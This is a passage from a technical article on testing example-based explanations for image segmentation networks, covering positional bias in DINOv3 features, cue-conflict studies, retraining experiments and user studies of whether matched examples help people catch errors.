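| DINOv3, large | 50.6 | 52.0 | 66.4 | 68.6 |
| DINOv2 | 50.5 | 50.8 | 66.8 | 67.1 |

The correction helped every version of DINOv3, most of all the base version. It barely changed the older DINOv2, whose similarity maps also showed much weaker traces of position. Cuttano and colleagues suspect that the effect is strengthened by DINOv3's training objective, which preserves the pattern of similarities among patches. They think DINOv3's different way of encoding position may also contribute, but they didn't test either explanation.

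The correction also improved segmentation. INSID3's mIoU rose from 54.5 to 57.6 percent on COCO-20i and by 2.7 points on PASCAL-Part, a benchmark of object parts. GF-SAM gained 1.8 points on average over nine datasets when it ran on DINOv3.

The removed directions may contain more than position. The large version of DINOv3 has 1,024 numbers per vector, so the correction deletes almost half of the available directions. These include anything that all patches of a noise image share, which may be unrelated to position.

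Two experiments support the positional explanation. The first averaged the features over 12 flipped or distorted copies of each image, which also blurs position. This raised mIoU on COCO-20i to 56.5 percent, achieving about two thirds of the full gain. The second compressed the features to their 32 main directions of variation. The corrected features still matched 7.8 percent more of the points within 0.10 than the original ones did, so the correction had not removed the information needed for matching.

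Removing position does not always improve an explanation. INSID3 computes its labels from the corrected vectors when it matches images, so a display of its matches should use them too. But an ordinary segmentation network may use position, for instance to label the top of a street scene as sky. Correcting the vectors only for the search would then hide part of what the network relies on. Searching with both versions and comparing the lists is better, because a match that disappears after the correction probably depended on position.

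A simpler check is to shift the query together with its surroundings, for example by cropping the photograph on one side and extending it on the other. If the matches also move to the new position, they probably depend on position. Finding that most matches come from the same part of the frame is only weak evidence of this in a dataset like Cityscapes, where roads are almost always at the bottom.

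### Evidence about the surroundings

The best evidence that segmentation networks use the surrounding scene comes from erasing it, as Hoyer and colleagues did for the cow on a road. For a query region $R$ and a class $c$, their method looks for the mask $M$ over the surroundings that minimises

$$\lambda \lVert M\rVert_1 + \frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{u\in R}\max\bigl(f_c(x)_u - f_c(x_M)_u,\; 0\bigr).$$

Here $f_c(x)_u$ is the network's score for class $c$ at pixel $u$ of the original image $x$. The altered image $x_M$ keeps the object and the surroundings selected by $M$, and covers the rest with a constant colour. The first term keeps the selected area small, and the second penalises any drop from the original score. If the object alone is enough to preserve that score, the best mask is empty.

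Hoyer and colleagues tested the method on a bias they had planted. They placed handwritten digits on backgrounds with one texture in the upper half and another in the lower half. In each biased training set, one digit always appeared with a particular texture. Networks trained on these images segmented that digit less accurately without that texture, so they had learned to rely on the background. Over 90 percent of the context highlighted by the method was in the half with the planted texture, compared with about 50 percent for gradient-based maps, which is no better than chance.

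They then applied it to Cityscapes, where the classes "rider" and "person" look alike apart from the bicycle or motorcycle. The table shows how much of the highlighted context fell on bicycles and buildings.

| True class | Network's label | Share on bicycles | Share on buildings |
|---|---|---|---|
| rider | rider | 22% | 11% |
| rider | person | 10% | 24% |
| person | person | 3% | 22% |
| person | rider | 18% | 13% |

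The pattern suggests that a nearby bicycle makes the network more likely to predict "rider", even for a pedestrian. But the shares also depend on what each photograph contains. Riders labelled "person" may have had less of their bicycle in view for the network to use.

Context can also be a single object, such as the hurdle in Dreyer and colleagues' horse image. They traced the prediction back through the network to parts of the input, so their finding doesn't depend on a comparison with training images. It suggests that horses and hurdles may often appear together in those images. One could test this by moving the horse to a field without hurdles and repeating the search. If horses beside hurdles drop out of the top ten matches, the hurdle contributed to those matches as well as to the label.

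The matches and the effects of erasing context can also conflict. Suppose all ten matches for a cow are animals on roads. If erasing the road from the cow's picture changes neither its label nor its matches, the road in the matched pictures is incidental. If erasing the road changes the matches but not the label, the vector contains information about the road that isn't needed to label the cow.

### Texture, shape and colour

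When the matches survive a change of scene, the question is what inside the region they rest on. Most research on this concerns classifiers. A common test uses style transfer to give the shape of one class the texture of another, such as a cat with elephant skin, and counts which of the two classes the network chooses. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (2026) gives the usual score as

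$$\text{shape bias} = \frac{N_{\text{shape}}}{N_{\text{shape}} + N_{\text{texture}}}.$$

If a network chooses the shape's class for 30 images, the texture's class for 70 and something else for 900, its shape bias is 0.3, because the score ignores the last 900. The images also don't cleanly isolate the two cues. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* shows examples in which the supposed texture still contains contours, and *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (2025) points out that the texture also carries colour.

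Mütze, Grabowsky and colleagues (2024) studied how much a segmentation network can learn from shape, texture and colour (*On the Influence of Shape, Texture and Color for Learning Semantic Segmentation*). They trained networks from scratch on images that contained only some of these cues and tested them on ordinary images. To remove texture, they smoothed colours along edges but not across them. To remove shape, they cut out patches of each class, combined them into mosaics, and filled random polygons with pieces of the mosaics. To isolate colour, they used a network that processes one pixel at a time.

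The figures below are mIoU in percent. CARLA is a driving simulator, and PASCAL Context contains everyday photographs. The last two columns are for DeepLabv3.

| Cues in the training images | Cityscapes, DeepLabv3 | Cityscapes, SegFormer | CARLA | PASCAL Context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 65.22 | 66.35 | 75.65 | 45.45 |
| All, but in grey | 64.21 | 64.47 | 75.73 | 45.39 |
| Shape and colour | 42.22 | 50.48 | 61.46 | 31.32 |
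| Texture and colour | 20.10 | 31.88 | 56.51 | 17.75 |
| Outlines only | 13.38 | 11.31 | 11.35 | 4.71 |
| Colour of one pixel | 11.31 | not reported | 15.60 | 4.91 |

Hue matters little when the other cues are present, since training on grey images lowers the score by at most 2 points. Shape with colour always scores higher than texture with colour, yet Mütze and colleagues conclude that neither shape nor texture clearly dominates. The grey results give some support for this conclusion. On CARLA, grey texture reached 46.07 percent and grey shape only 37.10, probably because the simulator has few textures and they distinguish the classes well.

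The low score for outlines mostly reflects the difference between training and test images. When Mütze and colleagues converted the Cityscapes test images to outlines too, mIoU rose from 13.38 to 55.80 percent. The same mismatch may lower other scores in the table to a lesser degree, so the scores reflect both how informative each cue is and how well it transfers to ordinary photographs.

The comparison also mixes shape with global structure. A smoothed street scene still has its road at the bottom, its sky at the top and its cars on the road, while the random polygons have no such layout. Some of the advantage of the network trained on "shape and colour" may therefore come from scene and position.

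The pixel-level results are more useful for interpreting matches. Mütze and colleagues compared accuracy near the borders between classes with accuracy inside segments. On Cityscapes, the shape network was 19 points more accurate than the texture network near borders (56.49 against 37.16 percent) and 13 points more accurate in the interior. On CARLA, it was 22 points more accurate near borders but 7 points less accurate in the interior. A match for a patch in the middle of a road may therefore depend on different cues from a match for the kerb, and averaging the whole road into one query vector would hide the difference.

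Heinert, Gottwald and colleagues (2025), in *Shape Bias and Robustness Evaluation via Cue Decomposition*, a team that includes three of the same researchers, tested 23 segmentation models already trained on ordinary images. They measured each model's mIoU on smoothed images, $Q_S$, and on images whose polygons contained random pieces of the same photograph, $Q_T$. Their shape bias is

$$S = \frac{Q_S/s}{Q_S/s + Q_T/t},$$

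where $s$ and $t$ are the average scores of all the models. A value above 0.5 therefore means that a model relies on shape more than the average model does. On Cityscapes, one version of SegFormer scored about the same on both sets, with an mIoU of 39.2 percent on smoothed images and 40.0 on shuffled ones. Its shape bias is nevertheless 0.579, because most models do much worse on the smoothed images.

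Heinert and colleagues report that transformers tend to be more shape-biased than other models. They also tested one model, Mask2Former, with both a convolutional and a transformer encoder. On Cityscapes, its shape bias was 0.480 with the convolutional encoder and 0.571 with the transformer. On ADE20K, it was slightly higher with the convolutional encoder (0.515) than with the transformer (0.502), so the general tendency does not reliably predict the shape bias of an individual model.

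Mütze and colleagues, by contrast, found that the ranking of the cues was nearly the same for both types of network. The findings are compatible, because a network that can learn from a cue may not rely on it when others are available. Heinert and colleagues' score has the same weakness as the earlier comparison. Smoothing preserves the layout of the scene and shuffling destroys it, so a transformer that uses more of the surroundings could appear to rely on shape.

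Changing only the inside of the query region avoids this problem. For the cow in network A, the road would stay unchanged while one version smooths the hide and another shuffles blocks of pixels within the cow's outline. Shuffling preserves the outline, so a third version should distort it. If smoothing the hide replaces most of the ten matches but distorting the outline replaces few, the matches depend mainly on texture. Recolouring the cow without changing the pattern of light and dark would show whether its brown colour also matters.

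## Testing whether an example explains the prediction

Editing an image by smoothing a cow's hide or moving the cow to a meadow shows what a match depends on, but not whether the match explains the label. The test for that depends on how the example is said to be linked to the prediction. A claim of similarity concerns the vectors of one trained network, so one can check it without changing the training data. To test a claim that the model uses stored examples to compute its prediction, one changes those examples and reruns the model. To test a claim that a training example influenced the prediction, one changes the training data and retrains the model.

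### Three minimum requirements for similarity

In *Evaluation of Similarity-based Explanations*, Hanawa, Yokoi and colleagues (2020) propose three tests for methods that rank training examples by their relevance to a query. They developed the tests for classifiers.

- **Model randomisation.** Rank the training examples with the trained network, then again with a network whose weights are random. The correlation between the two rankings should be close to 0, because a ranking that stays the same doesn't depend on what the network learned.
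- **Identical class.** The top-ranked example should belong to the class that the network predicts for the query.
- **Identical subclass.** Merge the dataset's classes at random into two groups and train a network to tell the groups apart. If cats and trucks are in the same group, the top-ranked example for a correctly classified cat should still be a cat.

The tests used two image, two text and two numerical datasets, with 500 test examples in each of ten repetitions. The table shows the average percentage of queries that passed.

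| Ranking by | Model randomisation | Identical class (%) | Identical subclass (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine of the raw inputs | failed | 66.9 | 62.1 |
| Cosine of the last hidden layer | passed | 88.8 | 63.6 |
| Cosine of all hidden layers | failed | 87.1 | 73.8 |
| Influence function | passed | 37.2 | 30.9 |
| Dot product of gradients | passed | 70.1 | 40.3 |
| Cosine of gradients | passed | 99.6 | 75.3 |

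Influence functions and the gradient dot product did badly because a few training examples have very large gradients and rank highly for almost any query. The cosine between gradients removes this effect by ignoring their size. Hanawa and colleagues recommend the cosine, and Bacha and George cite these results as a reason for using it in their training heat maps.

The gradient cosine also has an advantage in the class test, because the label is part of its formula. For a linear classifier it factors into

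$$\cos(\nabla L, \nabla L') = \cos(r, r')\,\cos(x, x'),$$

where $x$ is the feature vector and $r$ is the predicted probabilities minus the label, written as 1 for the labelled class and 0 for the others. Suppose the classes are cow, horse and sheep. A query that the network labels "cow" with probabilities (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) has $r$ = (−0.4, 0.3, 0.1). A training cow with (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) has $r'$ = (−0.2, 0.1, 0.1), and the first factor is 0.96. For a training horse with (0.2, 0.7, 0.1), $r'$ is (0.2, −0.3, 0.1) and the first factor is −0.84. The horse therefore ranks below the cow even if its features are identical to the query's and the cow's barely resemble them.

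A method that ignored the features and picked any training example with the predicted label would score 100 percent on the class test. The subclass test is harder to pass this way. When Hanawa and colleagues ranked examples by the first factor alone, the success rate fell to about chance.

None of the three tests measures influence. The gradient cosine did best on them, but its scores did not correlate with the effect of retraining in the small MNIST3 experiment described earlier. The influence function's low score doesn't mean that it estimates influence badly, because the most influential training example doesn't have to look like the query.

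### A shared label in an image with many classes

The class test is weaker still for segmentation, because one image can contain many classes. *Sparse, Efficient and Explainable Data Attribution with DualXDA* (2024) notes that, for a classifier with $C$ equally common classes, a random ranking passes the test with probability $1/C$, which is 5 percent for 19 classes. But if a street scene contains 10 of the 19 classes on average, a randomly chosen training image contains the class of a randomly chosen query about 53 percent of the time. For a query region of road, the probability is close to 100 percent, because nearly every street scene has a road.

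Comparing regions instead of images helps, but the chance level still varies by class. If 40 percent of the stored locations are road and 1 percent are pole, a random match passes 40 percent of the time for a road and 1 percent of the time for a pole. An evaluation should therefore report the results for each class next to its chance level.

The test also counts some of the most useful matches as failures. In the invented model at the start, the region nearest to the mislabelled cow was another cow that the model also called "horse". That match would fail the test, although it points to an error the model makes on both cows.

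The subclass test transfers better to segmentation. One could merge cow, road and pole into one group and horse, sky and car into another, retrain the model, and check whether the examples retrieved for a cow are still cows. But roads are usually at the bottom of the picture, so ranking examples by position alone would pass the test for many roads. That ranking is therefore a good baseline.

A stricter form of model randomisation randomises only the final classifier, $w_c$ and $b_c$. The predicted labels then become meaningless, but the feature map doesn't change, so a search for the nearest training regions returns the same list. The search therefore depends on what the encoder learned but not on the step that turns vectors into labels. Testing whether the matches carry the information behind the labels requires comparing a neighbour vote with the network's output.

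### Removing an example that the model uses

When a model labels an image by comparing it with stored examples, one can delete an example $e$ and measure the average change in the query region:

$$E(e) = \frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{u\in R}\bigl(p_c(u) - p_c^{-e}(u)\bigr).$$

Here $p_c(u)$ is the original probability of the predicted class at location $u$, and $p_c^{-e}(u)$ is the probability without the example. The measurement has to include only locations inside the region because scores for the whole image can hide the effect. If a pole covers 100 pixels of a 512 by 512 image, relabeling the entire pole changes the labels of 0.04 percent of the pixels.

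Suppose deleting the displayed cow lowers the probability of "cow" in the query region from 0.90 to 0.60, while deleting a randomly chosen stored cow instead lowers it to 0.88. The effect specific to the displayed cow is 0.30 − 0.02 = 0.28. If deleting the displayed cow also lowers the probability for a second cow elsewhere in the photograph by 0.30, the example affects the model's predictions for cows in general and is a poor explanation of this region.

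A few-shot model with a single support image cannot run without that image, so the test has to replace it. Using a different photograph of a cow tests whether this particular example matters. Using a photograph of a horse, with the horse marked, tests whether the model uses the support image at all. Near-duplicates should be deleted together, because if only one is deleted, the model can still use the other.

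Examples found afterwards, as in PiPS, can't be tested this way, because they play no part in the prediction.

### Masking training regions and retraining

Suppose a network labels a cow "horse", and an influence method attributes this prediction to 20 training regions, all of them horses. To test this, one can retrain the network while ignoring the loss on those 20 regions, then measure the probability of "horse" in the cow's region.

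Masking any 20 horses leaves the network with less evidence about horses, so the probability might fall whichever 20 are masked. The control therefore masks 20 randomly chosen horse regions with the same total area. Training also varies from run to run, so each condition needs several seeds. Here are invented results for five seeds, with a new random set of control regions for each.

| Seed | Nothing masked | Linked regions masked | Random regions masked | Random minus linked |
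|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.70 | 0.15 |
| 2 | 0.64 | 0.52 | 0.65 | 0.13 |
| 3 | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.74 | 0.05 |
| 4 | 0.69 | 0.48 | 0.66 | 0.18 |
| 5 | 0.67 | 0.56 | 0.65 | 0.09 |
| Mean | 0.70 | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.12 |

Masking the linked regions lowers the probability by 0.14, while masking random horses lowers it by 0.02, a difference of 0.12. The differences in the last column have a standard deviation of 0.051 across the five seeds, so the standard error is $0.051/\sqrt{5} = 0.023$ and the 95 percent interval runs from 0.06 to 0.18. Together, the 20 linked regions therefore influence this prediction more than other horses do.

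With only one run per condition, the experiment could have been badly misleading. For example, comparing the unmasked network from seed 2 with the masked network from seed 3 would have shown the probability rising from 0.64 to 0.69.

The result doesn't show which of the 20 regions mattered, or that the influence method found anything a similarity search would have missed. To test the second point, the control should be 20 horse regions that a similarity search ranks as highly as the linked ones. If masking those has the same effect, the developer could have used the similarity search without computing gradients.

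The experiment in the table takes 15 training runs. A developer with a limited budget would do better to test a few important links this thoroughly than to test hundreds with one run each.

### Two thousand pixels are not two thousand observations

If the query region in that experiment has 2,000 pixels, five seeds produce 10,000 differences between the control and the linked condition, but these are not 10,000 independent observations. If they were treated as independent, a standard deviation of 0.2 between pixels would give a standard error of 0.2/√10,000 = 0.002. This is about a tenth of the correct figure, so almost any difference would look significant.

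Neighbouring pixels are far from independent. On a grid with one location per 8 by 8 pixels, the whole region has only about 31 locations, and interpolation fills in the rest. Those locations have overlapping receptive fields. All of them also share one set of weights, so a training run that happens to favour "horse" is likely to favour it across the region. If $n$ observations have an average correlation of $\rho$ with one another, their mean is only as precise as that of

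$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

independent observations. For 2,000 pixels and a correlation of 0.5, this is 2.

Averaging over the region first and counting each training run once, as the table does, solves this problem. A claim about many queries also needs many query images, which should be counted by patient or video because adjacent slices and frames are nearly identical. More queries don't make up for too few seeds, since all of a network's predictions depend on the same random seed.

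### Do matched patches help people catch errors?

A link between an example and a prediction can pass all of these tests and still mislead the person who looks at it. The largest experiments on this problem are about image classification.

*Visual correspondence-based explanations improve AI robustness and human-AI team accuracy*, by Giang Nguyen, Mohammad Reza Taesiri and Anh Nguyen, reports a study of 709 lay participants recruited online. Each participant saw 30 images with a classifier's label and its confidence, and accepted or rejected each label. The researchers sampled equal numbers of right and wrong predictions. Some participants saw no explanation, and others saw up to five similar training images, either on their own or with boxes around five matched patches in each. The classifiers explained with boxes compute their labels from these patch pairs, so the boxes show image regions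 used in the prediction.

These results are for bird species, in percent. "Matched patches" refers to CHM-Corr, the better of two patch-matching classifiers. The acceptance rate for correct labels in the second row is calculated from the paper's overall rejection rate.

| Explanation | Wrong labels accepted | Correct labels accepted | Accuracy of participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.8 | 89.9 | 65.5 |
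| Nearest training images | 66.8 | 96.3 | 64.8 |
| Matched patches | 46.6 | 86.0 | 69.7 |

Seeing whole training images made people more trusting, whether or not the label was right, while seeing matched patches made them more sceptical. The researchers suggest that the nearest images all resemble the query as a whole, so they look convincing even when the label is wrong. The patch method picked more varied images, and some of its boxes fell on background, which may have raised doubts.

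The rows differ in more than the explanation, because the groups saw different classifiers and different mistakes. Participants who saw the same patch classifier's explanations with the boxes hidden are a better comparison. Their accuracy was 65.7 percent, four points lower than with the boxes, a significant difference. On ImageNet, where most people already know the objects, the boxes made no significant difference, and participants without any explanation did best, at 81.6 percent accuracy.

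Which display is better also depends on how often the model is wrong, which was half the time in the experiment. Suppose it is wrong for 10 images in 100 and people keep the same acceptance rates. With matched patches, they would accept 4.7 wrong labels and reject 12.6 correct ones, a total of 17.3 mistakes. With whole images, they would accept 6.7 wrong labels and reject 3.3 correct ones, a total of 10 mistakes, which is the same as if they accepted every label. Matched patches are then the better choice only if a missed error does much more harm than an unnecessary second look, as it may in medicine.

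### Prototypes and confirmation bias

*HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) tested prototypes and heat maps in 19 studies, each with 50 people recruited online. In the agreement task, participants saw one prediction with its explanation and judged whether the prediction was correct. In the distinction task, they saw explanations for four possible classes and tried to pick the correct class. The studies hid the class names so that participants had to rely on the explanations.

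With ProtoPNet on bird photographs, participants believed 73.2 percent of the correct predictions and 53.6 percent of the wrong ones. In the distinction task they chose correctly 54.5 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for guessing. The 54.5 percent figure covers only birds that the network had classified correctly.

Kim and colleagues conclude that explanations lead people to believe predictions even when they are wrong. Their evidence is stronger for heat maps than for prototypes. Participants believed 67.2 percent of the wrong predictions with Grad-CAM, a standard heat map method, and 53.6 percent with ProtoPNet, which uses prototypes. The ProtoPNet figure has a standard error of about 5 points, so it can't be distinguished from the 50 percent expected by chance. The studies had no group without explanations, because a prediction with neither a name nor an explanation would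 give people nothing to judge. They therefore can't show how much trust the prototypes added.

Participants also rated how similar each prototype looked to the matched part of the bird. Their ratings did not correlate significantly with the network's similarity scores, which fits the earlier finding that close vectors don't always look alike. But the reported $p$-values correspond to only ten data points, too few to detect a moderate correlation.

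*On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) criticizes HIVE for asking people to rate vague qualities on a fine scale, which produces unreliable ratings, and for not showing them the activation values that the network uses. Those values might have helped participants tell a strong match from a weak one.

Participants still valued explanations, even though these had not reliably shown them which predictions were wrong. They said they would switch to a model without explanations only if it were more accurate, by an average of 6.2 points for low-risk uses and 10.9 for high-risk ones.

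### Evidence from doctors

The studies so far are small and give only limited evidence that medical experts can recognize a poor match. Gallée, Lisson and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Explainability of Attributes and Prototypes for a Medical Classification Model*, asked six radiologists to judge whether 36 lung nodules were malignant. They saw the model's prediction for every nodule. For a third of the nodules they also saw scores for features such as roundness, and for another third they saw both these scores and prototype images. The model was wrong in half of the cases.

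The radiologists were most accurate with prototypes when the model was right and least accurate with them when it was wrong. When it was wrong, their confidence in the model also tended to rise as they were shown more explanation. Showing the scores alone did not cause this harm. Each condition had only six wrong predictions, and they came from different nodules, so a few difficult cases could account for the pattern. The radiologists also saw only a single slice instead of the full scan. Four of the six radiologists nevertheless said that the prototypes made their work easier.

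*2-Factor Retrieval for Improved Human-AI Decision Making in Radiology* (Solomon, Jalilian and colleagues, 2024) tested 69 physicians, 25 of them radiologists, on 12 chest X-rays each. In one condition, the system showed four X-rays with a confirmed diagnosis that matched its prediction. These images illustrate the label but don't show what the model compared or learned from.

| Display | Accuracy when the AI was right | Accuracy when the AI was wrong |
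|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.45 | 0.24 |
| AI diagnosis only | 0.64 | 0.27 |
| Diagnosis and heat map | 0.65 | 0.25 |
| Diagnosis and four example images | 0.69 | 0.27 |

Physicians did just as badly without any AI on the X-rays it got wrong, so their errors when using it probably reflect hard cases rather than over-trust. The advantage of showing example images over showing the diagnosis alone is well within the margin of error. Solomon and colleagues report that the gap in performance between cases the AI got right and cases it got wrong did not differ significantly between displays.

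Other work is narrower. In *Human-aligned Deep Learning* (2025), a single radiologist rated ProtoPNet's prototypes in what the thesis calls a preliminary investigation. In *Explainable Uncertainty Estimation for Reliable Medical AI* (2026), five medical experts classified blood cells and agreed with wrong predictions in 12 of 30 responses, although they could see the model's uncertainty. *Exploring Radiologists' Expectations of Explainable Machine Learning Models in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) points out that earlier user studies each covered a single type of scan or a single use. In one study it describes, ten radiologists looked for prostate lesions, which is closer to segmentation, but the explanations were heat maps and similar post-hoc displays, along with measures of uncertainty.

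For segmentation with examples, 26 lay people rated *PiPS*, but they did not have to find errors. No published study appears to measure whether matched training regions help radiologists, or anyone else, notice a wrong mask. Such a study could give users a mixture of good and faulty masks, let them accept or redraw each one, and measure the remaining error. One group should see the mask with its matched regions, another the mask alone, and a third the mask with random training regions of the same class. If the random regions raise trust as much as the matched ones, people are responding to the presence of examples rather than to what the matched regions show.

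### A good match for a bad mask

Over-trust is harder to detect in segmentation than in classification because a mask can be partly wrong. Suppose a network outlines 100 pixels as tumour, of which 80 are tumour and 20 are healthy tissue. If each tumour pixel has the feature vector (1, 0) and each healthy pixel (0, 1), the average for the region is (0.8, 0.2). Its cosine similarity to a training tumour with the vector (1, 0) is 0.97. A reader who sees such a close match may accept the whole outline, including the 20 healthy pixels that surgery or radiation should avoid.

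A matching tumour example supports the claim that the region is mostly tumour, but not the position of the border, which is often what the user needs to check. Looking up matches separately for a thin strip along the border would help, because the wrongly labelled part could then retrieve healthy tissue. Showing the closest regions of the second most likely class next to those of the predicted class would also help, because examples that only support the predicted label can't give users a reason to reject it.

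### When the example is a patient

Showing a training region from a hospital scan reveals that the patient's data were in the training set, and often reveals a diagnosis too. Removing the name may not be enough, since Kai Packhäuser and colleagues showed in 2022 that a neural network can usually tell whether two chest X-rays come from the same person. Street scenes have a similar problem with faces and number plates.

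Showing only a small patch around the match reveals less, but it also removes the surroundings that may have produced the match. Another option is to search only images whose subjects have agreed to be shown. If one patient in ten has agreed, the closest match is probably missing from the search, and the caption should read "nearest among the images we may show". This restriction makes the match in a similarity link somewhat less close, but it is a much bigger problem for an influence link, because a region that didn't influence the prediction can't replace one that did.

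In 2021, Helena Montenegro, Wilson Silva and Jaime Cardoso proposed replacing the displayed image with a generated one. Their generator alters a medical image so that a network trained to recognise patients can no longer identify the person, and is meant to preserve the signs of disease. They designed it for classification, and a version for segmentation would also have to keep the outline of the organ or tumour in place and preserve enough of the surrounding anatomy to show the context.

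How much faithfulness is lost depends on how the example is linked to the prediction. If the link is similarity, one can run the generated image through the network and measure how far the similarity drops. Suppose the real match had a similarity of 0.94, the replacement has 0.88, and 30 other training regions lie above 0.88. The replacement is then no longer the nearest example, and the display should give its own similarity instead of the original's. If the link is computation, the model would have to store the replacement's vector as its prototype for the picture and the computation to agree again. That would make it a different model, and its accuracy would need to be measured again.

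This repair doesn't work for influence, because the network never trained on the generated image. A developer with access to the hospital's data can still mask the real region, retrain the network, and report the measured effect alongside a replacement image labeled as artificial. Everyone else has to trust that report because they can't see the real example.
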